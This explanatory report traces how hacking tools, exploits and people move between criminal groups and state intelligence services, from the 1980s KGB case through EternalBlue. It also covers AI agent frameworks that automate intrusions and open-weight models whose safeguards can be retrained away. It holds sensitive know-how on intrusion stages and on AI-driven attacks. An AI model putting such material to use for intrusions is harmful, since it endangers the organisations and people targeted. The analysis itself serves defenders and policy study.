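# How offensive AI techniques move between criminal groups and state security services

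## Who the attackers are and what passes between them

Criminal groups and state security services both break into computer networks, and tools, techniques and people have moved between them since the 1980s. State security services are the intelligence, military and internal security agencies that run hacking operations, such as Russia's FSB, GRU and SVR or China's Ministry of State Security. Governments have hired criminals and bought their software, and criminals have picked up attack code that government agencies wrote. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025), financially motivated hackers have worked for hostile governments since the earliest network intrusions.

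AI is now among the tools that pass between criminal groups and state security services. Both use AI models to write attack code, and both use software built around these models to run much of an intrusion. The spread of earlier tools is some of the better evidence on how fast AI tools will spread and whether investigators will still be able to identify who was behind an attack.

### The steps of an intrusion

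Suppose a group wants money from a freight company. It starts by finding out which of the company's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run, and who works on the help desk. Security specialists call this stage reconnaissance.

The group then needs a way in. It may find a flaw in the company's software and use an exploit, which is code or a technique that takes advantage of the flaw. If the vendor does not yet know about the flaw, both the flaw and any exploit for it are called zero-days. Breaking into some devices, especially phones, takes a chain of several exploits. The group can also get in without a flaw by emailing an employee a link to a false login page, which is phishing, by ringing the help desk and posing as a colleague, or by logging in with a password that somebody else stole. Verizon's yearly study of breaches, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), found that, leaving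 aside mistakes and misuse, 31% of some 20,000 breaches began with a software flaw, 16% with phishing, 13% with stolen credentials and 6% with an invented story, often told by phone. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which draws on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, handled in 2025, gives exploits almost the same share, 32%.

A single laptop is rarely worth much to the attackers, so they collect passwords from it, use them to reach other machines, and work towards an administrator's account that controls the rest. Along the way they install malware, which is software made to damage or disrupt a computer or to get into it without permission. The malware is often a backdoor, which lets them come back later.

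In the last step, the attackers do what they broke in to do. At the freight company, the group copies customer files and then sets off ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's data and holds it for payment. Mandiant found that ransomware groups now also go after backups, so victims must either pay or rebuild. A spy in the same network might take all the same earlier steps, then read the company's email for months without doing anything visible. The early steps look much the same for criminals and spies, so much of the equipment can pass between them.

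### What each side wants and does well

Many attackers are criminals who want money. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that in 2024 Mandiant responded to almost four times as many financially motivated intrusions as state-backed ones. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) attributes at least 52% of attacks with a known motive to extortion or ransomware, and 4% to espionage alone. Both firms can only count the attacks they see, and extortion is easier to see because the attacker has to contact the victim to get paid. In Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases, 44% of victims first learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Spies don't notify their victims, so the true ratio of criminal attacks to spying is probably lower than either firm's count.

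The criminals' other strength is their market. One group writes malware, another breaks into networks, and another rents out servers and ignores complaints about them. Most have several suppliers and several customers, so when police shut down one service, its clients move to another. The market is also fast. Some groups only gain initial access to a network, then pass it to a partner. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell because the first group, which used to advertise its access on underground forums, now often installs the second group's preferred malware during the initial infection. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved this division of labour.

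State services want to steal secrets and, in wartime, to break things. North Korea's also want revenue. Preparing an operation against a well-defended target takes months of research and custom work, as Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) note in a study of AI-run attacks for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and state services can fund that work without depending on the next ransom. They are also patient. Across all of Mandiant's 2025 cases, intruders stayed in a network for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, but for espionage the median was 122 days. State hackers also have legal protection, because a government does not prosecute its own officers for hacking foreigners on its orders, and a foreign indictment is mainly a risk when the accused travels.

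States and criminal groups each have something the other lacks. A state that buys criminal malware saves the cost of writing its own and loses little if a defender discovers it. The purchase also makes attribution harder, which means judging which person, group or state is responsible for an attack. A criminal who deals with a state may get exploits that no ordinary gang could afford to develop, or a promise that the police will not pursue them. Some groups, such as the Chinese contractors known as APT41, spy for the state and also steal for their own profit.

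### Five things that can change hands

A finished tool is the easiest thing to pass on, because the seller keeps a copy and the buyer doesn't need to understand how it works. When a seller supplies the same tool to many users, it becomes commodity malware, and investigators who find it on a victim's machine learn little about who put it there.

A flaw loses its value sooner, as the vendor issues a patch and users install it, but patching is often slow. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used. According to the *2026 DBIR*, organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws found in their systems, and the median time to a complete fix was 43 days. A group that receives an exploit after its first owner has finished with it can therefore still find many vulnerable systems.

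Attackers can learn a method without another group teaching it to them. Once a newspaper has described how a gang talked a help desk into resetting a password, any other gang can try it. Access to a victim, by contrast, means a working password or a foothold in one particular network, and it stops working as soon as the victim notices.

Skilled people also move between these groups. They can find flaws, build tools and decide what to do when a tool fails, and unlike the other items here, they can't be copied. Such people are scarce, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues count that scarcity among the main limits on how many groups could run sophisticated operations.

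### The routes

Offensive techniques have moved between criminal groups and state security services by five routes. The most direct is hire, where a state pays or pressures criminals to work for it. US indictments over WhisperGate, the malware that wiped Ukrainian government computers in January 2022, accuse a Russian civilian of running the systems used to stage it. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks this civilian was probably a criminal contractor. Such a contractor is a proxy, meaning a non-state actor who carries out operations that a state directs, supports or knowingly tolerates.

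A purchase requires no closer relationship between a criminal group and a state service. For example, Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, has used malware that anyone could buy on criminal forums.

In a leak or capture, the original owner loses control of a tool or of access to infected machines, and another group picks it up. Turla, a group that Google links to the FSB, re-registered expired internet domains that had once controlled Andromeda, a criminal malware family, and so took over some of the machines it had infected. EternalBlue moved in the opposite direction, from the US National Security Agency, which developed it, to criminals.

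One group can imitate another without any contact between them. A Chinese espionage group that Google tracks as UNC2286 left a ransom note largely copied from the criminal DarkSide operation, and Google found no link between the two. UNC2286 apparently left the note to make its spying look like extortion. Evidence planted to make an attack look like someone else's work is called a false flag.

Criminal groups and state services may also draw on the same public source. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes an AI-driven intrusion tool that a developer posted openly in July 2026, ostensibly for authorised security testing. Various attackers were using it by August. The developer withdrew it in October, but by then other people's copies were spreading independently.

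### What would prove a transfer

Similarity between two attacks is weak evidence that anything passed between the attackers. To show a transfer, an investigator has to find the same item with both groups, establish that one had it first, and rule out other ways the second could have obtained it. The best evidence is a trace of the handover, such as a payment, chat log, confession, or server record.

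When two groups use the same technique, two common explanations involve no transfer between them. The first is independent invention. When a vendor announces a flaw, any competent group can study the announcement and write its own exploit, so several groups may attack the same product in the same week without having communicated. The second is a shared public source. If two groups both run ARTEX, each may have downloaded it. The capability has spread to both groups, which matters a good deal for defenders, but this is not evidence of a relationship between them.

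Some shared items are stronger evidence of a transfer than others. APT41 stole digital certificates, which are electronic credentials used to authenticate software, and other Chinese groups later used them. Those groups could not have created the same certificates independently, so they must have obtained them from someone else, but the certificates alone do not show whether this was through a gift, a sale or a common supplier.

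A case involving Russia's SVR is less certain. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that criminal password-stealing malware had infected some of a European victim's computers shortly before the creation of a login token that the SVR then used. The timing is consistent with the SVR buying stolen credentials, but nobody observed a sale, and Google says only that the credentials "likely" came from a third party's campaign. The evidence is weaker still for UNC5174, a Chinese access broker who exploited two newly announced flaws in early 2024. Several other China-linked groups used exploits for the same flaws, and they may have been the broker's customers or may equally have read the same announcements.

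### Language models, AI agents and open weights

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, including computer code. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a user's input. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used.

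An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run in a loop in which it plans a step, acts, reads the result and acts again. Attackers now use software that directs one or more agents through the steps of an intrusion. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) calls this software an agentic offensive framework. One example, ARTEX, has no model of its own, so its user connects it to a commercial service or an open-weight model. The framework and the model can therefore spread separately, and removing one leaves the other in place.

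An exploit works against one flaw, so it stops working for spies and thieves alike where users have installed the patch. Even a worm, which spreads by itself, follows the same steps on every machine it infects, so a single patch can stop all the copies. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that AI agents break this pattern because they adapt at each step. An agent that finds one way in closed can use the same model to look for another in a different company's product. Patching still removes the particular flaw, but it cannot remove the general ability to find and use flaws, because that ability is not in the victim's software.

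CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks by November 2026. In its assessment, they let attackers move faster, reach more organisations and try more paths into each, but don't change attackers' methods or the flaws they target. So the uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, has so far been in speed and scale. Prompt patching remains worthwhile because attackers still target the same flaws.

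Of the things that pass between these groups, a model is most like a skilled person, except that many copies of it can work at once. It does not come with a victim's password or a government's protection. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues forecast that if running capable models becomes cheap enough, criminal groups could carry out operations that once took a state's resources, and individuals could carry out operations that once took a criminal group.

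Who holds the weights determines whether anyone can take the capability back. A company that hosts a model can suspend an attacker's account, and malware that relies on the model then stops working properly. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which puts off casual users, but copies on private machines survive. People who have those copies can retrain them to remove the safeguards, and a developer who later fixes a fault cannot make anyone install the fixed version.

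## Criminal hackers working for intelligence services, 1986 to 2019

The earliest recorded transfers involved people more than software. Starting in 1986, a few hackers in West Germany broke into American computers and sold what they found to the KGB, the Soviet security service. Several of the best-documented cases from the next three decades also involved particular hackers who already had access to something an intelligence service wanted.

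### The West German hackers and the KGB

In August 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, looked into an accounting error on the laboratory's computers and found an intruder. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how the laboratory let the intruder carry on, printed out every keystroke and traced the connections. Over ten months the man tried to enter about 450 computers, most at military and defence-contractor sites, and got into more than 30. He searched them for words such as "nuclear" and "norad". Stoll's team wrote fake files about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defence programme, to keep him connected long enough for a trace. He spent over an hour reading them, and the trace led to Hanover.

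He used ordinary methods, relying on published flaws and unchanged default passwords, and Stoll thought him patient rather than brilliant. The first sign that he had a customer came a few months later, when someone wrote from Pittsburgh to ask for more of the fictitious documents. The FBI found that the writer had connections to East European governments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Calls Stolen Data Sensitive, Not Secret* (1989).

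West German police arrested three men in March 1989. Prosecutors alleged that one of them, a former croupier, had acted as the contact with the KGB, according to the Deseret News article *3 W. German Hackers Face Charges of Spying for KGB*. *The KGB Hack* (2019), a talk at the German hacker congress 36C3, identifies the KGB agent's list of wanted items as the West's own list of technologies barred from export to the Soviet bloc. At trial, all three men admitted obtaining computer codes to sell to a KGB agent in East Berlin. They received suspended sentences of 14 months to two years because, the judge explained, nobody could prove substantial damage to West Germany or its allies, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Hackers Guilty of Selling Codes*.

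The confessions establish that a sale took place, but the KGB may not have got much for its money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German 'Hackers' Tricked KGB, Paper Says*, a German newspaper quoting investigators' notes reported that the hackers had tricked the KGB into paying up to $164,000 for largely public information. Stoll, however, told the Los Angeles Times that the hackers had taught KGB officers how to break in and had given them passwords. If so, the KGB acquired a method and some access as well as documents, and could have kept using the method after the arrests. But Stoll was not at those meetings, and he made the remark before the trial.

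### Estonia and Georgia: attacks without a proven order

In April 2007 Estonia's government was preparing to move a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn. For three weeks attackers flooded the websites of ministries, banks and news outlets with junk traffic, a method called a denial-of-service attack. According to NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre, the attackers were apparently pro-Russian individuals and groups acting spontaneously. They shared modified attack tools on Russian-language forums and later rented botnets, networks of infected computers controlled by one operator. The second wave was much more sophisticated than the first.

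Somebody paid for the botnets used against Estonia, and the attacks improved from one wave to the next, which suggests some organisation. Neither fact identifies a government, since botnet owners will rent to anyone. Russian-language traffic is at most a clue to where the attackers came from. To prove that a government directed the attacks, investigators would have needed an instruction from an official, a payment, or evidence of who was behind the forum posts. In 2009 Sergei Markov, a member of Russia's parliament, said that an unnamed aide had organised the attacks, but that the aide had acted alone. Sachs (2009), in *Behind the Estonia Cyber Attacks*, knew of nothing to corroborate reports that a Russian official had accepted responsibility.

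The evidence about Georgia is somewhat stronger. The US Army's *Georgia's Cyber Left Hook* dates attacks on Georgian websites to 19 July 2008 and heavier attacks to 8 August, as Russian troops moved into the breakaway region of South Ossetia. The US Cyber Consequences Unit, an independent research institute, concluded that civilians had carried out the attacks with the cooperation of the Russian military and organised crime (Jackson 2009, *Russian Military, Organized Crime Involved in Georgia Cyberattacks*). The botnets in the first wave had close links to Russian organised crime. SC Media adds that the organisers had advance notice of Russian military intentions and that the attack tools seemed to be written or customised for this campaign.

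Investigators could examine the servers and botnets that support the criminal part of this finding, but the evidence for the military part is largely timing, as ITPro's *Russian cyber criminals supported Georgia attacks* makes clear. Georgian forces had begun their own operation the day before the August attacks, so an organiser who only followed the news could have struck on the 8th. Customised tools suggest preparation, which makes advance notice more plausible. But the public accounts do not identify who would have given it, and the Kremlin denied involvement.

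### GameOver Zeus

Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian programmer known online as Slavik, wrote Zeus, malware that steals banking passwords. From 2011 he was one of two leaders of a group that ran a version called GameOver Zeus. Its infected machines relayed commands to one another, so police had no central server to seize. *GameOver ZeuS* (Sandee, 2015), a study for the Dutch security company Fox-IT, put the network at around 200,000 infected machines on average. The group called itself the "business club" and had more than 50 members. New members typically paid a fee and shared their profits. The FBI estimated the losses at over $100 million.

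Sandee found commands that searched some of the network's infected computers, in Georgia and Turkey, for documents with government secrecy markings and for named employees of intelligence agencies. The Turkish searches in 2013 included terms about arms shipments and Russian mercenaries in Syria. Other commands looked for information from members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. After a more pro-Western government took power in Ukraine, the operators began using a botnet from their bank fraud to search for politically sensitive material there.

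The searches are good evidence of a customer with intelligence interests, since a bank thief has no obvious use for a Turkish police file, but weaker evidence of who that customer was. Sandee thought it quite likely that Bogachev took part, because he had set up those servers and had full access to them. But Sandee called it speculation that this work earned Bogachev protection in Russia. Computertrends' *GameOver ZeuS criminals spied on Turkey, Georgia, Ukraine and OPEC*, which covered the accompanying conference talk, went further and reported spying "on behalf of Russia". The US charges of 2014 did not include espionage; Virus Bulletin's *Game over for GameOver Zeus botnet?* (2014) lists them as wire fraud, bank fraud and unauthorised interception.

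No known payment or message connects Bogachev to a Russian intelligence service. If a Russian service was the customer, it could with little effort search thousands of computers that thieves had already infected, and any victim who found the malware would have suspected bank fraud. Bogachev already had the money from the fraud, so the benefit to him would have been protection from arrest. He was still free in 2015 despite a $3 million reward.

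### The Yahoo breach

In the Yahoo case, US prosecutors named the intelligence officers as well as the hackers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo* describes the allegations in the 2017 indictment. Dmitry Dokuchaev and his superior Igor Sushchin worked for the FSB, Dokuchaev in its Center 18, the unit the FBI was supposed to contact in Moscow about cybercrime. One of their hackers was Alexsey Belan, whom US grand juries had already indicted twice. European police arrested Belan in 2013, but he escaped to Russia before they could extradite him. Russia received an Interpol notice asking for his arrest, but according to the indictment, the two officers put him to work instead.

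Late in 2014 Belan copied at least part of Yahoo's user database, with details of more than 500 million accounts, and got into Yahoo's internal tool for managing accounts. He and the officers used the database and the tool to find people of interest and to forge the cookies that tell a website a user has already logged in. They opened at least 6,500 accounts this way. The victims included Russian journalists, US and Russian officials and staff of a Russian cybersecurity company, but also employees of a US airline and a Swiss bitcoin firm.

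When a target used another email provider, the officers turned to Karim Baratov, a hacker living in Canada. They asked him for access to more than 80 accounts and paid him a commission for the passwords. Canadian police arrested him in March 2017. He pleaded guilty and received five years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *U.S. v. Dmitry Dokuchaev et al*.

The FSB gained access to mailboxes it could not lawfully have demanded from an American company. Baratov got a fee, and Belan gained more. While inside Yahoo, he searched users' mail for gift card and credit card numbers, took the contacts of at least 30 million accounts for a spam campaign, and earned commissions by redirecting search traffic. The officers also allegedly told him about FSB investigations and the techniques the FSB used to identify criminal hackers, which would have helped him in any later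 crime.

Baratov's guilty plea supports the account of his own work. The allegations against the two officers and Belan remain unproven, though they are unusually specific and include dates, targets and a division of labour.

### Evil Corp

Maksim Yakubets led Evil Corp, a Moscow group that grew out of a family business in financial crime. The group used its Dridex malware to steal bank logins and later moved into ransomware. *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (UK National Crime Agency, 2024) puts the group's total extortion at $300 million or more.

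The group also had family ties to the state. In 2017 Yakubets married the daughter of Eduard Benderskiy, a former senior FSB official, according to *The FSB's personal hackers*, an investigation for the news site Meduza (Yapparova, 2019). In 2019 the US Treasury alleged that Yakubets had worked for the FSB since at least 2017 and had stolen classified material for Moscow (The Moscow Times, 2019).

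The National Crime Agency went further in October 2024, stating that before 2019 Russian intelligence services had tasked Evil Corp with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies, and that Benderskiy was a key enabler of the relationship. Yakubets handled the contacts himself. The agency's longer paper, which The Insider quotes in *Organizer of hitmen from FSB's Vympel unit, along with six other Russians*, describes him as "developing or seeking to develop" relationships with officials of the FSB, the SVR and the GRU. This wording does not specify which of the three services he worked with.

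Evil Corp's gain is clearer than the state's. After the US indicted and sanctioned Yakubets in December 2019, Benderskiy gave senior members security and used his influence to keep the Russian authorities from pursuing them, according to the National Crime Agency. The services apparently gained intrusions into allied countries, but CrowdStrike, a US security company, notes that the 2024 reports gave no further details of these. Outsiders therefore cannot check who chose the targets, what Evil Corp stole or whether anyone paid for it. The National Crime Agency may well have good evidence that it cannot publish, but its account is less detailed than the Yahoo indictment.

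### Two theories of the relationship

Tim Maurer, in *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), sorts relationships between states and hackers by how tightly the state holds the leash. In delegation, the state gives a hacker specific work and keeps effective control over it, much as a client does with a contractor. In orchestration, it supports a group that shares its aims, perhaps with money or tools, but leaves the group to choose what to do. In sanctioning, the state knows about the hacking, could stop it and lets it continue because it benefits. (Sanctioning here means approval, not the financial penalties that the US and UK imposed on Evil Corp.)

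Baratov's work is plain delegation, since the officers chose each account and paid him for the password. Belan's is harder to classify because the officers directed his work against Yahoo but didn't need to order him to search for gift cards. The gift card search looks like sanctioning, except that Maurer's term implies a state standing by, and these officers were allegedly helping Belan avoid capture. Because one hacker could have two kinds of relationship with the same officers through a single break-in, Maurer's categories work better for particular operations than for whole groups.

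Evil Corp also fits more than one category. Its thefts from foreign banks fit sanctioning. The tasked operations would be delegation if officials set the targets, or orchestration if they only encouraged the group to spy on NATO countries, and the published evidence does not show which they did. Bogachev's fraud fits sanctioning at least from June 2014, when his indictment was public and Russia left him alone. His intelligence searches look like delegation, but that remains a guess because no client has been identified. Orchestration may fit the volunteers who attacked Georgia better than it fits any of the three criminal cases, if someone in the military did tip off their organisers.

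Florian Egloff, in *Semi-State Actors in Cybersecurity* (2022), compares such hackers with privateers, private ships that a government licensed to attack enemy vessels in wartime and that kept a share of what they seized. Unlike a contractor model, this comparison explains why a state would let its helpers go on stealing, since what they steal is part of their pay. Belan's spam and Evil Corp's bank thefts cost the Russian state nothing and kept skilled people in practice. GameOver Zeus also fits the comparison, as its users could load attacks on banks in any country except Russia, much as privateers left their own country's ships alone.

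The comparison with privateers fails because none of the three Russian cases involved anything like a privateer's licence. A privateer carried a written commission that named its enemies, and a court normally ruled on whether a captured ship was a lawful prize. The commission protected the crew and showed which government stood behind them. In the Russian cases, secrecy was much of the attraction for the state. A closer parallel is the Elizabethan captain who raided Spanish ships with the queen's quiet approval and could be disowned if the raid went badly. Egloff's history also describes how governments struggled to control such men, some of whom turned to piracy when their commissions ran out. Evil Corp's later career is at least consistent with that pattern. Some members went on to use ransomware from another criminal group, LockBit, years after the tasking that the National Crime Agency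 describes.

### Tolerance or control?

Russia's failure to arrest a hacker does not necessarily mean that he works for the state, though observers often take it as a sign that he does. Police may take bribes or have little interest in crimes against foreigners, or a well-connected relative may intervene. Benderskiy protected his son-in-law's group, but he does not appear to hold any formal post in the security services, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. His protection could have been state policy or a family favour, and the hackers would have been equally safe either way.

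Avoiding Russian victims is also weak evidence that a hacker works for the state, because any criminal living in Russia has reason not to provoke the local police. A known contact in an intelligence service is weak evidence too, since the contact may be an employer, a protector or someone collecting bribes. RomCom, a criminal group, began spying on Ukraine's government in 2022. Google Threat Intelligence Group judges that the spying serves Russian interests but calls the group's precise relationship with the Russian state unclear.

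Better evidence that an intelligence service controls a hacker would show two things. The hacker did work that a thief would have no reason to do, such as reading a journalist's email or searching for a spy agency's staff list, and an official asked for it. A list of targets, a payment or a delivery of stolen data could connect the official to the work. The Yahoo indictment alleges both parts in detail. For GameOver Zeus, only the searches are public. For Evil Corp, the only public evidence is the agencies' statement that the requests took place. Records of how a service responded when a hacker refused a request or attacked the wrong target would also help, because a service that controls someone can punish disobedience. The public accounts of these three cases don't describe any such refusal or mistake.

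Whether a state directs criminal hackers or only protects them matters most for holding its government responsible, where international law sets its own test of control, and less for disrupting the criminals. According to the National Crime Agency, the 2019 sanctions made it harder for Evil Corp to collect ransoms and pushed many of its members underground. They would have done so whether Yakubets was taking orders from the FSB or was only protected by it.

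## State hacking tools captured and leaked, 2013 to 2019

The FSB officers in the Yahoo case chose the hackers they worked with, but a state that loses a tool cannot control who uses it next. Between 2013 and 2019, attack code from the US government and a company that supplied governments reached Chinese spies, North Korean and Russian state hackers, and ordinary thieves.

### How a state loses a tool

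Using a hacking tool exposes it, because an attacker who breaks into a computer over a network has to send the exploit to that computer, and anyone recording the traffic then has a copy. If the attacker also leaves files behind, the victim can reverse engineer them, which means taking them apart to work out how to rebuild them. Files are more useful than a recording, because a recording covers a single attack and leaves out whatever the attacker didn't use in it.

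An insider can copy an agency's hacking tools, along with the instructions, before anyone has used them. An outsider can do the same by breaking into a server that stores them. That server may belong to the agency, one of its suppliers, or a third party whose machine the agency uses to launch attacks.

A spy service that obtains a hacking tool and keeps it secret may be able to use the flaw it exploits for years. Publishing the tool makes it available to everyone at once, but also alerts the vendor, who can write a patch.

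### Two American exploits in Chinese hands

Security companies use the name Equation Group for a highly skilled set of hackers whom researchers believe to be a unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to *Buckeye*, a 2019 report by the security company Symantec, another espionage group was using Equation Group tools by 31 March 2016, 379 days before they became public. That day the group, which Symantec calls Buckeye, attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. Its exploit installed a version of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group backdoor. Symantec doesn't attribute Buckeye to a country, but CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, describes the group as Chinese.

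The dates rule out the later public leak as the source. Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar also differed from the leaked one and worked on newer versions of Windows. Buckeye never used the Equation Group's program for managing its tools, which suggested to Symantec that Buckeye had obtained only a few of them. Symantec favored the explanation that Buckeye had rebuilt the tools from recorded network traffic, and found less support for a breached server or a disloyal insider as the source.

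Lechtik and Grossman's *UPSynergy* (2019), an analysis for the Israeli security company Check Point, gave more evidence for a recording. When two computers connect, they use identifying numbers that normally differ from one session to the next. Buckeye's program contained fixed ones, along with unused fragments of messages and what looked like the names of somebody's computer and user account. A programmer might copy these details from a recording but would have no reason to include them when writing the program from scratch. Buckeye had also found its own zero-day to make the exploit work on newer versions of Windows. The Equation Group had already solved that problem another way, so a group with the American exploit files could have avoided that work.

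Lechtik and Grossman think the recording probably came from a Chinese machine that the NSA attacked while Buckeye was monitoring it. It could also have come from a machine elsewhere that Buckeye had already broken into. Nobody has produced the recording, so the evidence for copying comes from leftovers in the code. These make copying likely but are poor evidence of where it took place.

In March 2017 Microsoft attributed an exploit for a newly patched Windows vulnerability to APT31, a Chinese espionage group. The American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin had caught the exploit in use. It gives an attacker who already has access to a Windows computer full control of it. In *The Story of Jian*, Itkin and Cohen (2021) of Check Point compared it with EpMe, a 2013 exploit from the American Equation Group, and concluded that APT31 had cloned EpMe in 2014.

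To rule out independent invention, Itkin and Cohen looked for similarities that were not needed to exploit the flaw. Both exploits opened a window called "h", used the same print-job number and contained the same two-character string, which means nothing in Chinese, Korean or Japanese. When they changed these details in a reconstruction of EpMe, it worked just as well. Independent programmers were very unlikely to make all the same arbitrary choices, and Itkin and Cohen found no sign of a third program that both groups could have copied.

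APT31's mistakes are the best clue to who copied whom. Its version included code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. That code had a purpose in the American toolkit, where EpMe shared a module with a second exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31's programmers also named the wrong type of flaw in a note they left in their version. They may just have had trouble with English, but the two errors suggest that they didn't fully understand what they were using.

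Unlike Buckeye, APT31 must have had the exploit files themselves, since its copy reproduced details of both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions. Itkin and Cohen suggest three possible explanations without choosing between them. APT31 may have captured the files during an American operation against a Chinese target, during one on a third party's network that APT31 was also watching, or by breaking into the Equation Group's servers.

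Criminals did not visibly benefit from either capture. A service that captures an exploit has good reason to keep it secret, and Symantec's Eric Chien told CBS News that it was surprising Buckeye had used the tools for so long "without anyone noticing". Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017, but someone kept using its exploit with other malware until at least September 2018. Symantec could not tell whether Buckeye had passed the exploit on or was still using it with new tools.

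### The Hacking Team breach

On 5 July 2015 an unknown hacker announced on Twitter that they had broken into Hacking Team, an Italian commercial surveillance vendor (a company that sells tools for breaking into phones or computers, usually to governments). The hacker published more than 400 gigabytes of the company's files, according to Security Affairs' *Hacking Team exploits in the wild*. The files included messages, client records and exploits for unpatched flaws in Flash Player, Adobe's program for showing video and animation in web browsers.

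Criminals could already use such exploits at scale through exploit kits, which try several exploits on anyone who visits a booby-trapped web page and install malware if one works. The Finnish security company F-Secure saw attacks on Flash rise from 6 July, one day after the leak, according to *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* by its researcher Patricia (2015). SecurityWeek named three kits that had the exploit before Adobe released a patch on 8 July, and F-Secure later listed six. Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day* reported that one kit used the exploit to install the ransomware CryptoWall.

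Attacks began to fall about two days after the patch, then rose again when criminals began using a second Flash flaw from the same files. The log in Zeus News' *Exploit Integration* (2015) dates the first public reports of that flaw to 10 July and its appearance in exploit kits to 11 July.

Malwarebytes, another security company, called the first case one of the fastest it knew of, "possibly thanks to the detailed instructions left by Hacking Team". The kit developers received the exploit with instructions, while Buckeye had to work backwards from a recording. Once a developer added the exploit to a kit, every customer of that kit had it too.

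Spies also used the leak. *The Italian Connection* (Moran and Koehl, 2015) found several espionage groups, apparently in China, using two of the Flash exploits, and concluded that someone had built at least two kits for producing attacks and shared them among the groups. This happened within about five weeks of the breach. Years later, the iPhone exploits known as Coruna and DarkSword also passed from vendors to spies and thieves.

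### EternalBlue, date by date

EternalBlue attacked the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files and printers. The victim didn't have to open anything, so an attacker could combine the exploit with a program that searched for other vulnerable computers and infected them too.

The Shadow Brokers, a group whose members remain unidentified, appeared in August 2016 and offered Equation Group tools at auction. On 8 January 2017 they published a file list showing that they had the Eternal exploits. On 14 March Microsoft fixed the flaws used by EternalBlue and three related exploits in an update described in *MS17-010* (2017). The Shadow Brokers released the tools publicly on 14 April, according to CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017). Microsoft responded in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) that its updates already covered most of the exploits.

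The timing of the patch looks like more than luck. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) pointed out that Microsoft credited nobody with finding these flaws, although it credited many people with finding others. The NSA may well have seen the January list and warned Microsoft. But Microsoft told Engadget that it can leave out a name for several reasons, such as when an employee reports the flaw.

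| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after patch | Days after leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 | – |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 | 0 |
| 24 April | Possible start of the Adylkuzz criminal campaign | 41 | 10 |
| 2 May | Adylkuzz campaign under way | 49 | 18 |
| 9 May | A security company publishes its own version of the exploit | 56 | 25 |
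| 12 May | WannaCry begins | 59 | 28 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins | 105 | 74 |

US prosecutors attributed WannaCry and NotPetya, the two most famous attacks with EternalBlue, to states. But criminals were using EternalBlue in a large campaign before either attack. Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* describes how researchers put a vulnerable machine online to catch WannaCry. Within 20 minutes, Adylkuzz infected it instead. Adylkuzz uses victims' computers to generate the cryptocurrency Monero for its operators. The campaign had begun by 2 May and perhaps on 24 April, when payments to one of its accounts increased, though Proofpoint was not sure that the earliest sample had arrived through EternalBlue. Proofpoint's early estimate was that Adylkuzz might be larger than WannaCry, but the company gave no count of infected machines.

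Others may have been even quicker. Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack* cites researchers who found DoublePulsar on tens of thousands of computers by 21 April, a week after the leak, though the counts do not show who installed it.

WannaCry, which began on 12 May, encrypted files, demanded payment in bitcoin and spread by itself within a victim's network and across the internet. It reached hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries. In England it affected at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, and the health service had to cancel 6,912 appointments in a week. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* attributes WannaCry to the Lazarus Group, a hacking team that works for the North Korean government. The charges against the programmer, Park Jin Hyok, remain unproven.

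The North Koreans probably had unintended help from RiskSense, a security company that had reverse-engineered EternalBlue. On 9 May, RiskSense published its own version so that professional testers could check their clients' systems. WannaCry, which appeared three days later, likely contained code copied from that version, according to research by BAE Systems cited in an FBI affidavit that the U.S. Department of Justice released. The FBI also found that someone at a North Korean internet address had been reading about efforts to write code for the exploit.

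Someone using the same address had been following Microsoft's vulnerability reports since 23 March, three weeks before the leak. emptywheel's *In Media Res* (2018) cautions that the FBI did not say whether this was unusual. A state hacking team might well read such reports every month.

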